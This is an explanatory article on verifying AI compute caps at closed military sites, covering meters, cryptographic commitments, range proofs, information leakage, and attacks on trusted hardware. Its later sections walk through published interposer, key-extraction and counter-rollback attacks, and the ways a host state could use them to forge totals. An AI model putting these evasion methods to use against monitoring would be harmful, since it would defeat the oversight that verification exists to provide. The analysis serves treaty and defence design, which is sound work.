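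Another version compares the pattern of a chip's power use with the pattern expected from its declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this to Nvidia's H200 chips, using recordings in which training is hidden inside declared use of finished models. The recordings sample the current ten million times a second. A military would have good reason to refuse such a detailed record, because it is meant to reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. A meter that releases one energy figure per quarter reveals much less.

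### Network taps, cameras and the retrofit design

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. It can show what chips send one another, but not how many operations they perform between transmissions, unless someone works out or repeats the calculation. Cameras and sealed racks do not count operations, but they help to show whether anybody has opened a server, bypassed a meter or moved a cable. Most data centres already have cameras.

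*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working paper that argues against totals, describes a system that combines these tools and that engineers could fit to existing data centres. Its author, Naci Cankaya, thinks rival states should stop trying to build complex chips that both can trust. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip's behaviour by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and such changes are nearly impossible to find. In Cankaya's system, each side would use its own electronics, and both would have to inspect only simple parts without any logic, such as a splitter made from two glass fibres fused together.

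The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Technicians put a group of AI chips, perhaps a few hundred, behind a small number of network links and place a tap on each link.
2. The taps turn the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that serve as commitments.
3. A fibre splitter sends the hashes to both states. The host recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the taps have added nothing.
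4. The host keeps the original data, with a list of what each stretch of traffic was for.
5. Later, the verifying state picks some hashes at random. The host feeds the matching data into an isolated evaluation room in its own data centre.
6. At least three small computer clusters in the room, one from each side and one from a third party, repeat the work separately. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

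Checking only a random sample of records keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Three hundred checks have a 95% chance of catching a host that falsifies 1% of its records, and 3,000 checks have the same chance if it falsifies 0.1%. Repeating the recorded work also shows how heavily the chips were used, so the system could both count operations and identify their purpose.

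Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of what the hardware it monitors costs, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Some parts are already sold commercially, such as the network taps that stock exchanges use to record trading. Others exist only as plans, such as a fixed-circuit filter that would remove hidden messages from network traffic.

The design relies on close physical supervision instead of trust in the chips. Someone has to record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, guard the perimeter, inspect random components, and watch for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the taps. At an excluded site, the host has refused most of this. The site's models and data would also go into machines chosen by the verifying state, in an air-gapped evaluation room in the same building. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits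 from that room could matter.

A totals-only system could use the same principle without the evaluation room. Each side could build an electricity meter, and technicians could fit both to the same cable. The site would release the energy figure only if the two meters agreed. This would verify the reading for that cable but would not rule out another cable into the building.

### Comparing the meters

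Ansari classes coarse power monitoring as ready to deploy and on-chip metering as still needing research and development. One estimate in that paper is that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take four more years to become widespread. The table compares the options for an excluded site.

| Meter | Accuracy | Readiness | Secrets exposed | Who must trust what |
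|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | Potentially close to exact, if nobody interferes | Circuits exist; secure reporting does not | Few, if only the sum leaves | The verifying state must trust the chip, its maker and its firmware |
| Guarantee processor | Good, if several sources agree | Years of development | Few leave the site, but the processor may have access to data and programs | Both states must trust the processor and its enclosure |
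| Security blocks | An upper limit, from the licences issued | Design only; needs new chips | Little about the work, but many random bits leave the chip | The verifying state must trust the chip's layout; the host must trust the issuer to renew licences |
| Electricity meters | Loose; depends on the chips' efficiency | Meters exist; secure versions need work | Energy use, and the type of work if readings are frequent | The verifying state must trust the meter, the wiring and the declared chip types |
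| Chip-hour count | An upper limit that treats every active hour as full speed | Close to ordinary billing; secure versions need work | How many chips were active | The verifying state must trust the meters and the chip count |
| Network taps with repeated work | High for the samples checked | Some parts exist; the whole system is unbuilt | Models and data enter the evaluation room | Each state trusts its own electronics; both rely on guards, cabling and inspections |

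## How can totals leave the site without carrying secrets?

Whatever meter the parties choose, its readings start inside a building that probably has no outside connection. Suppose a site has performed 2.0 × 10^24 operations in a quarter. As an illustration, its report could travel like this:

1. An official carries in a fresh random number on paper and types it into the collecting device.
2. The device requests a signed reading from every registered chip, checks the signatures and adds up the readings.
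3. It enters the result in a form whose fields and lengths both states agreed in advance, adds the random number and signs the whole message.
4. Host officials read every character, compare the message with the agreed form and check the signature.
5. The message crosses the air gap on paper or over a one-way link.
6. The verifying state checks the signature and the random number.

The incoming number needs as much care as the outgoing report. If the verifying state chose the number, it could look random but be a coded command to a backdoor in the device. The parties could instead take the number from a public source that neither controls and nobody can predict.

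A one-way link, or data diode, has a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can return. Armed forces often point these links inwards to bring data into a secret network without letting any out. A diode that points outwards stops outsiders from sending commands in, but it does not limit what leaves, which depends on the review in step 4.

Armed forces already release data from secret networks to less secret ones through gateways called cross-domain solutions. These typically accept only approved formats, check the content against fixed rules and, for sensitive releases, require a person's approval. A message with a few short fields is much easier to check than a document or image, which has many places to hide data.

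The gateway's own software could also leak secrets. Proofcraft (2026), a software verification company, announced in August that it had completed a mathematical proof that seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system), stops programs from learning information without authorisation. The proof applies to seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors and rests on stated assumptions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. A gateway built on seL4 would still need correct rules about what to release, which the proof does not cover.

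Sending the totals out on paper avoids most of this software. A 3,072-bit RSA signature is 768 characters long in hexadecimal, and a clerk could retype it in less than an hour. Retyping also removes any faint marks that a printer might have hidden on the page. The host would still need a signature scheme that gives the device no choice of signature, so that it can't hide secrets in the one it produces.

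### Adding sites without showing them

A state with several excluded sites may be willing to reveal their sum but not the figure for each base. Commitments make this possible if they use a formula that survives multiplication. Everyone knows a large prime *p* and two numbers, *g* and *h*. To commit to a figure *m*, the device at a site picks a secret random number *r* and computes

*C* = *g*^*m* · *h*^*r* mod *p*.

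Cryptographers call this a Pedersen commitment. Multiplying several of them adds up the figures inside:

*C*₁ · *C*₂ · *C*₃ = *g*^(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃) · *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃) mod *p*.

The example below uses tiny numbers, *p* = 167, *g* = 4 and *h* = 9, and counts operations in units of 10^23.

| Site | Operations | *m* | *r* | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
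| B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35 | 12 | 97 |
| C | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10 | 30 | 47 |
| All three | 6.5 × 10^24 | 65 | 49 | 150 |

The host gives the verifying state the three commitments, 3, 97 and 47, and the two sums, 65 and 49. The verifying state multiplies the commitments and gets 13,677, which leaves a remainder of 150 when divided by 167. It then computes 4^65 · 9^49 mod 167, which is also 150, and accepts the total of 6.5 × 10^24. It learns nothing else about the sites, because a commitment of 97 could contain any figure from 0 to 82, each with a different *r*.

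With numbers this small, the host could easily find another total that fits 150. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, which makes this search infeasible as long as nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*. The parties could derive *h* from a public text, such as the treaty, so that neither side could choose an *h* whose relationship to *g* it already knows.

A host could still cheat with a negative entry. Exponents in the example repeat after 83, so an entry of 53 acts as −30. If the host added a fourth site with that entry, the total would open to 35 instead of 65, hiding 3.0 × 10^24 operations. The remedy is a range proof:

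1. The host writes the figure in binary with a fixed number of digits, for instance 20 as 010100.
2. It makes a separate commitment to each digit.
3. It proves that each of these contains 0 or 1, without showing which.
4. The verifying state raises each digit's commitment to the power of its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on), multiplies the results and confirms that they equal the original commitment.

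Six binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 63. With a prime of realistic size, the number that acts as −30 has dozens of digits, so it cannot fit.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and some are in everyday use. One kind, the *zero-knowledge predicate proof*, shows that a hidden value meets a condition. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) cites the shielded payments of the cryptocurrency Zcash as evidence that such cryptography works at scale.

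None of this shows that the figures were true when the host committed to them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims that depend on an outside source, such as a laboratory test on a secret molecule. It proves that some of these claims cannot be checked in zero knowledge, even if the checker may take as long as the original computation. But if the source signs each answer, every such claim can have a zero-knowledge proof, under a standard assumption about hash functions.

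At an excluded site, the meter is the outside source, so it has to sign the commitment to its own reading. The host and the meter should choose *r* together, since a meter that picked it alone could hide a message in it. Chiesa and colleagues also have to assume that the signer keeps its key private and signs only genuine answers, and a host that controls the building will try to break both assumptions.

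Another option is to do the addition on shared computers. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes running computations on private data in a data centre that both sides have verified. An article in Lawfare explains how one party can run agreed code on its own data and the other can check the result without seeing the data. Such a centre could do much more complicated calculations than a sum. Commitments are simpler if only a sum is needed, because the individual figures stay with the host.

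### Hiding how many sites there are

A list of three commitments reveals that there are three sites. The host could instead submit twenty every quarter, using zeros for the seventeen it doesn't need. Because each commitment has its own random *r*, a commitment to zero looks like any other, and multiplying by it leaves the total unchanged. A state with only one excluded site would benefit most, since anyone reading the list would otherwise know that the total was that site's figure.

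The empty entries need signatures too, or the host could replace a busy site's entry with a zero. One solution would be to register twenty collecting devices and let the host keep the spares in storage, where they would correctly sign zeros. Every registered chip would have to report to one of the twenty. Otherwise the host could leave a device unconnected and run an uncounted site beside it.

Arms-control researchers have worked out a similar method for whole countries. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) suggested using it to get an early commitment to a figure from states reluctant to declare their warheads. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied the idea to North Korea. The United States wanted a full list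 of nuclear sites at the start of talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to pick targets if the talks failed.

The design lays a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over the map of North Korea, where 100 to 200 sites are expected. Each point gets a commitment, either to the details of a site or to the fact that nothing is there. The commitments form the bottom row of a tree. A hash function turns each pair of commitments into one short fingerprint, then each pair of fingerprints into another, and so on up to a single fingerprint at the top. A diplomat could bring that fingerprint to the first meeting on a piece of paper, and it would commit the country to its whole declaration.

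North Korea could then reveal one site at a time. It would give the details of that site and the neighbouring fingerprint at each of the tree's 18 levels, and the United States would recompute the number at the top. North Korea could release the details in stages, such as the location first and the number of warheads just before an inspection. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether the declaration included them. If the declaration did not include them, a special inspection would follow.

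Philippe and colleagues also describe periodic declarations in which each signed commitment includes a hash of the one before, so the host could not later change one quarter's declaration without invalidating every later one. An AI agreement could use the same chain, but ordinary hashes cannot be combined into a total. Its entries would have to be commitments that can be multiplied together to give a commitment to the sum.

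But an excluded site lacks the escrow's main safeguard. In North Korea, inspectors would eventually visit each site and find any false entry, whereas nobody would inspect a closed AI site. The host could still agree to open old entries after, say, ten years, when they no longer mattered militarily. Inspectors could then compare them with the counters of chips that had since left the site.

A more recent variant needs no treaty partner. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Patton and Podvig (2025) suggest that a state could decide on its own to limit its deployed missiles and periodically show that silos are empty. It would make an encrypted declaration, let a public random number generator pick the silos, and open those silos for satellites to see. An AI version would lack this last step, because satellites can't count computing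 operations.

### An exact figure, a rounded figure or only "below the cap"

The host also has to decide how much of the total to release. The table shows what outsiders would see before and after site A closes if the cap were 10^25 operations a quarter.

| Release | Three sites open | Site A closed | What the verifying state loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 6.5 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 | Nothing |
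| Rounded up to the next 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Small changes |
| "Below the cap" | Yes | Yes | All trends, and any sign that the total is nearing the cap |

The host should always round totals up. If it rounded to the nearest 10^24, it would report a total of 1.04 × 10^25 operations as 10^25, hiding 4 × 10^23 forbidden operations.

The host can prove that its total does not exceed the cap without revealing the total. In units of 10^23, the cap is 100, so the verifying state divides *g*^100 by the product of the site commitments. The result is a commitment to the unused allowance, here 35. A range proof then shows that this number is not negative. Petrie and colleagues want their guarantee processors to produce the same kind of claim.

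Nuclear inspectors have long worked on instruments that give such limited answers. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes information barriers, which measure a warhead in detail but display only "valid" or "invalid". *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that it is very hard to prove that a data-rich measurement contains no secrets, so its method gives the inspector a few simple counts and never a full spectrum.

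A yes-or-no answer is safe only if the question stays the same. If the verifying state could choose a new threshold each time, it could ask whether the total was below 5 × 10^24, then below 7.5 × 10^24, and halve the range with every answer. Twenty questions would narrow the figure to about a millionth of the original range. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a much more flexible system, in which an AI auditor inside protected hardware reads private files, answers true-or-false questions about them and signs the results. A military would presumably want to settle the full list of questions before giving such an auditor access.

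### What repeated totals give away

Totals that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when an analyst has many of them. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, discusses this risk in *Proving the Negative* (2026), a War on the Rocks article on American and Chinese monitoring. He argues that a series of attested totals may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. Outages and changes in the number of available chips may show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and purchases, the totals could indicate how fast a state can mobilise its computing in a crisis. Daley adds that a host must also consider what future AI systems might infer from stored reports.

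An analyst could learn about a single site by subtracting one total from another. Suppose three sites have 2,600 chips in total, 800 of them at site A. When site A closes, the reported chip count falls by 800 and the reported operations fall by 2.0 × 10^24. If the other sites carried on as before, the analyst could calculate that those 800 chips had run at about 32% of their peak speed. A satellite photograph of an empty car park would show which site had closed.

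An opening may reveal more. For example, if the chip count rises in spring but operations don't rise until autumn, the host needs about six months to put new chips to work, which is useful to know when planning for a war. If site B lost power for a month, the quarterly total would drop by about 1.2 × 10^24 operations without a lasting change in the chip count.

Longer totals don't help if the host publishes them exactly and often. A rolling total of nine quarters, updated every quarter, changes by

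newest quarter − the quarter that has just dropped out.

If reports of the rolling total began from zero, an analyst could work out every quarter's figure. The early increases would reveal the first figures, and each later one would equal the change in the total plus the known figure for the quarter that dropped out. Releasing only a proof that the rolling total is below the cap prevents this. The proof uses the product of the nine quarterly commitments.

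Recipients can also pool their totals. If one state receives the total for sites A, B and C, and an ally receives the total for A and B, they can subtract to find the figure for C. Statisticians encountered this problem long ago, when agencies released data from separate databases. *Privacy and Confidentiality in an e-Commerce World* concludes from their work that releases that are safe on their own may not be safe when combined.

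The other data may come from the agreement itself. AMC Insights (2026) proposes a global AI monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip exports, cloud usage patterns and voluntary telemetry. Suppose such a network found that the chips at the site in the sample report used an average of 4 megawatts. Dividing the site's 3.1 × 10^25 operations by the energy the chips used over 90 days gives about 10^12 operations per joule. An analyst could tell from this which generation of chips the site had, or how well its engineers used them.

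Daley gives no figures for any of these leaks. The article considers laboratories and cloud companies that keep tamper-evident records of chip use and must declare large training runs in advance, which reveals more than a quarterly total would. A total over several sites and thirteen weeks hides the pace of individual experiments well. Mobilisation is harder to hide, because a military that doubled its computing would probably keep it doubled for longer than a quarter.

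A host could hide many of these changes by running meaningless operations. If it aimed for 7.0 × 10^24 operations every quarter, it would add 5 × 10^23 to an ordinary quarter of 6.5 × 10^24. At 10^12 operations per joule, the added operations would use about 140 megawatt-hours, which costs about $14,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If one site failed, the others could run extra operations to keep the total steady. The total would still be a valid upper limit on real work, but the padding would count against the allowance and could not hide a surge above the chosen level.

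Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the claim about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A technical body would test how much information leaks when someone repeats queries or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show whether a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. No safeguard within the system can control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

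### The price in warning time

Longer reporting intervals hide short events but delay the discovery of a violation. Suppose the three sites normally perform 0.5 × 10^24 operations a week, but perform 1.5 × 10^24 in one week of crisis.

| Reporting interval | Normal total | Total including the crisis week | Increase | Longest wait for the next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 200% | 7 days |
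| 13 weeks | 6.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 15% | 91 days |
| 52 weeks | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4% | 364 days |

The tolerable reporting delay depends on how quickly the host could complete a forbidden run. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after the model exists and has been copied provides information rather than a warning. In the earlier example, the host has 600 chips and an allowance of 5 × 10^24 operations, under a ban on runs of 10^25. If it had put its whole allowance into one run, it would need 96 more days at peak speed to finish. Reports every 90 days would leave six days for review and delivery. With 300 chips, the host would need 193 days, so the parties could hold back each report for three months. With 10,000 chips, it would need less than six days, and no quarterly report would arrive in time.

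Delaying a report makes it less useful for tracking a crisis, but hides nothing from an analyst who waits. Three-month-old figures still show when a site opened and how busy it was.

Adding random noise can help protect secrets, but it makes the records less accurate. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) tested it on records of which specialised parts of an AI model handled each piece of text. Access to these records increased the share of training texts an attacker could identify by 8.4 percentage points, when the attacker wrongly flagged 1% of other texts. Light noise cut that gain to 5.6 points, and heavy noise cut it to 1.6. But the correlation between the noisy records and the originals fell from 1 to 0.92 with light noise and 0.59 with heavy noise. Coarser rounding had a similar effect, and no setting tested stopped the leak while keeping the records accurate.

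A cap needs less accuracy than that, since it matters only whether the total exceeds the cap. Noise is still a poor choice for treaty reports. If the real total stays the same, averaging sixteen quarterly reports reduces the noise to one-fourth of its original size. The parties would also have to agree on who picks the random numbers, because a host could pick low ones.

Proofs that the total is below the cap largely avoid the conflict between secrecy and speed. Each week, the host could make a new commitment and prove that the rolling total was still under the cap, while keeping the underlying figures inside the site. In a dispute, it could open the commitment for a single week. The verifying state would get its warning within days, and would learn nothing from fifty-two successful proofs a year except that the host had obeyed. It would learn more from a missing proof, because that could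 mean a power failure, a broken device or a host that had gone over the cap.

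## Could a host state forge reports from today's hardware?

A host state could probably forge any report from an excluded site that relied on today's commercial processors. The site's totals and proofs are only as trustworthy as the keys and counters that produce them, and those sit in the host's own building. Since 2025, university researchers have extracted signing keys from fully updated servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and a host state could spend far more.

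### An opponent that owns the building

The host state's engineers can keep a server open on a bench for years while they try to extract its key, and the guards work for the same government. The engineers can also buy more servers of the same model to practise on and use the instruments of a national laboratory. A criminal who wants the key has to get into the data centre, work fast and leave no trace, and a dishonest cloud customer has no physical access to the server.

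Spare chips matter because some attacks destroy the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines the protected mode of Nvidia's H100. That mode's security guarantees do not cover attackers who open the chip's package to probe the wiring inside. Such probing is difficult and very likely to ruin the chip, so a thief with one stolen chip might not risk it, but a host with 10,000 chips could ruin a hundred and report that 1% had failed that year.

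The host may also have influence over the manufacturer. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), nothing in the design of remote attestation stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from working together to issue valid attestations for a fake device. A state with its own chip industry could order a manufacturer to cooperate in this way.

Governments can also pressure private companies. A US national security letter demands records from a company and forbids it to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The engineer suspects, without proof, that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they sell. If they do, a government with power over the companies could demand the keys and would not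 need a laboratory.

### Attacks through the memory

Commercial trusted execution environments encrypt data on its way from the processor to the memory. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The memory comes on separate modules that plug into the motherboard, so someone can insert an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket and can read or alter the signals.

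In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced WireTap, an attack that used an interposer to extract an SGX server's attestation key within 45 minutes (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*). Users of two blockchain services, Secret Network and Crust, could have used the attack to handle sensitive data without protection while presenting attestations that it was protected (Goodin 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). Both services have since added safeguards.

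A team from Belgium and Britain announced Battering RAM the same month. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros, worked against both Intel and AMD, and needed only limited access to the motherboard. The attack let the researchers access protected memory and corrupt it or replace it with older contents. KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, says the attack leaves no trace. The interposer behaves normally during the server's start-up checks and begins to interfere later, according to The Hacker News (2025). Passing an electronic self-test on the day of installation would therefore be little evidence that the hardware's reports for the following quarter were genuine.

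WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reported an attack on servers with the newer DDR5. Earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but this team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, as a host state would.

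The outcome differed between manufacturers. On Intel servers that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, the team extracted the key that attestation depends on. They could then sign any statement without protected hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one forged statement passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

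On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team took signing keys from cryptographic software running in a protected virtual machine. These were not the keys AMD uses for attestation. But if a program that added up a site's operations kept its signing key in such a machine, the host could steal that key the same way.

Nvidia's protected mode depends on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. After breaking Intel's protection, Chuang and colleagues ran AI work with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer. They did not extract the GPU's own identity key, which Nvidia burns into the chip and which, as far as Gu and colleagues could establish, only one component can read. Their attack, TEE.fail, could therefore forge a total that software on an Intel processor had collected and signed, but it would not be enough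 to forge a count that the GPU had signed itself.

These attacks work because server processors encrypt the same data, written to the same place in memory, the same way every time. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats, and enough repetitions can reveal a key. Intel's early SGX for personal computers used a stronger method that made each encryption look different, but it covered only a few hundred megabytes. Servers may need to encrypt terabytes, and Goodin explains that the stronger method would slow them down severely. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

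### Attacks by software alone

Some attacks do not require anyone to open the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of a processor from AMD's EPYC Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the server's software and the ability to replace the firmware on its motherboard, both of which a host state would have.

Losing this secret is worse than losing an ordinary key because of how AMD handles security updates. Each firmware version has its own secret, from which the processor makes the key that signs its attestations. In simplified form, if *S*ᵥ is the secret for version *v*, the processor computes

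*S*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*S*ᵥ),

where *H* is a hash function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The chain starts from the root secret, which is *S*₂₅₅. Someone who breaks version 10 can calculate the secrets for versions 9, 8 and so on, but not for version 11. AMD can therefore repair a flaw, release version 11, and let verifiers refuse anything older. Someone with the root secret can calculate every secret in the chain, including those for versions that AMD has yet to release. Updating the firmware would no longer restore trust in that processor.

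AMD had mentioned the flaw that made the attack possible in a 2021 bulletin, without technical details. Shen and Qin were the first to exploit it successfully, and they reported this to AMD in January 2026. A meter at an excluded site might have to stay secure for as many years, while the host's engineers read every bulletin. The published attack works on Milan processors and does not show that root secrets could also be extracted from later generations.

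Attacks on SEV-SNP continued through 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack, made public in September, that lets whoever runs the server read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another that reads data from protected virtual machines by exploiting traces left in the processor's cache. An earlier flaw in Intel products, ÆPIC Leak, also let software extract secrets and forge attestations, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

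### What one stolen key can sign

A host with a device's private key can choose any reading *m* and compute a valid signature on *r* ‖ *m*, where *r* is the verifying state's fresh random number. If the site in the sample report had performed 3.1 × 10^25 operations, the host could sign a total of 2.0 × 10^24. The random number would not expose the fraud, because the host is signing a new message, not resending an old one. The commitments and range proofs would also pass, because the host would compute them correctly from the false total.

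The same kind of theft would let the host confirm a false number of chips or a false location. Copying a key does not change the device that holds it, so later reports would look normal. The verifying state would need other evidence, such as the site's electricity use, to suspect anything.

The host could forge a report by stealing only the key of the device that collects the chips' readings, because those readings stay inside the site and only the collecting device's signature reaches the verifying state. Falsifying the readings of individual chips would require many more keys. To hide 10^25 operations in a 90-day report this way, the host would need the keys of about 1,300 chips, the number that could perform that many operations in 90 days at peak speed. The collecting device therefore needs the strongest protection at the site.

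A treaty register would be stricter than ordinary commercial practice because it would accept only the keys on its list. Intel's standard checks accept any genuine processor in good standing, so a key stolen from one machine can be used for a machine elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues suggest similar lists for commercial users, limited to processors in physically secure places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, and it also assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach them. But at an excluded site, the host can physically reach every machine on the list.

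### Turning back the counter

A host that cannot steal the device's signing key may still be able to make the device sign a false figure. Suppose an agreement allows 5 × 10^24 operations over nine quarterly reports, and the cumulative counter has reached 4 × 10^24. The host saves a copy of the device's stored data, performs another 3 × 10^24 operations, and then restores the old copy. The device now signs a report of 4 × 10^24 with its genuine key, although the true total is 7 × 10^24. The host could do this every quarter, and the reported total would never reach the limit. Encrypting the stored data doesn't prevent this, because the host can restore a copy without reading it.

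The usual defence is a second counter, built into hardware, that can only go up. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) explains how it works:

1. Whenever its data changes, the device makes a short fingerprint of the new data.
2. It combines the fingerprint with the current value of the hardware counter and signs the result.
3. When it next loads the data, it checks the signature and confirms that the value in it matches the hardware counter.

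An old copy contains an old counter value, so the device rejects it. This protection works only if nobody can set the hardware counter back or stop it from advancing.

In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested such counters in ordinary PCs, where they help limit how often someone can guess a PIN. After a series of failures, the PC's security component normally allows only one new guess every ten minutes, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 69 days. With physical access and a cheap interposer, the team undid the record of failed guesses and needed at most 40 hours. For the six-digit PIN that can protect an encrypted disk, the longest possible search fell from 19 years to 20 days.

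Two separate weaknesses made this possible. Memory chips from Winbond, the leading supplier, leaked the key that protects the counter when the team disturbed their power supply, and AMD's controller did not check whether the counter had gone up. But the easiest attack, simply restoring an old copy, failed on every Intel machine the team tested and on every AMD machine whose memory had these counters. It worked on two AMD desktops without them.

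Werling and colleagues told the affected companies, but none committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits, so an attacker has to try more PINs. No similar change would protect a cap on operations, because a host that can set the counter back once can probably do it again.

A count held in a server's working memory is also at risk. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer that drops new data on its way to DDR5 memory, so the processor later reads the old data and accepts it as current. The memory is encrypted, but the encryption doesn't show whether the data is the latest version. A running total kept in such memory could miss updates in the same way, although the team attacked virtual machines and not an operation counter. They also forged attestations on Intel's TDX.

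Keeping the count inside the AI chip would put it out of reach of these interposers. The count would also have to survive a power cut, and one proposed solution is to burn tiny fuses as it rises. But fuses need careful protection too, as Shen and Qin extracted AMD's root secret because the processor restricted who could read its security fuses but not who could write to them.

The table compares the main attacks by what a host state could gain from each. The last column applies the results to an excluded site, a case none of the researchers studied.

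| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | What a host might falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 | Physical | Any statement signed with the stolen key |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Physical, briefly | Readings held in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Totals that the server collects and signs |
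| Milan root secret | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of software and firmware | Attestations for any firmware version |
| *Mior* | AMD SEV-SNP servers | Control of software | Attestations, and readings held in memory |
| DDRop | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the server | Recent updates to a count; attestations on Intel TDX |
| PIN counter attack | AMD and Intel PCs | Physical | A cumulative count |

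### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD do not dispute that these memory attacks work. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory, including against the replay of old data, would add significantly to the cost of running a server. Nvidia said that physical security reduces the risk to its GPUs.

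In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain that in most clouds, one company both runs the software and houses the machines. AMD designed SEV-SNP to defend against software attacks by that company, but assumed the company would not attack the hardware. AMD has begun to relax that assumption slightly. After researchers published a memory attack called BadRAM, it added a start-up check for that kind of manipulation.

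The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the manufacturers' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to guard against. The products' marketing has encouraged that belief. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen other organisations gave assurances that were misleading or wrong.

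Schneier's criticism of the marketing is fair, but the design still makes sense for most cloud customers, because a large provider has armed guards, strict controls on who may touch a server, and a reputation to protect. An excluded site may be guarded even more closely, but its guards would protect the people working on the forgery, a threat the manufacturers did not design these products to resist.

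Using them to verify a treaty would therefore take more than a software update. Ansari concludes that protected modes on AI chips still need research and development before governments could rely on them for this purpose. They would also be hard to inspect. Gu and colleagues found much of Nvidia's system closed and poorly documented, and had to infer how parts of it worked from patents and intercepted signals. Neither the host nor the verifying state could easily confirm that such a system was sound.

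### A meter has less to protect

The attacks on memory and attestation targeted general-purpose commercial processors, and the attack on the counter targeted ordinary PCs, so they do not show that a purpose-built, sealed meter would fail. Server processors must protect terabytes of memory on removable modules and run whatever software a customer brings, while a meter could run one short, fixed program. The readings from 10,000 chips fill 120 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of what Intel's early SGX covered with the stronger encryption. Designers could keep the key, the program and the readings inside a single package, with no memory socket for an interposer.

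Such a meter would avoid the compromise that made WireTap and TEE.fail possible, but its designers could still make mistakes like those in AMD's fuses or Winbond's counters. The meter's housing would also have to keep out engineers with years to work on it and spare meters to practise on.

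## What protection could hold against a host state?

A housing can protect a meter from the host state's engineers in three ways. A tamper-proof housing would keep them out. A tamper-responding housing erases its keys or disables the device when they get in. A tamper-evident housing does not stop them, but it shows traces of their entry that an inspector can find later.

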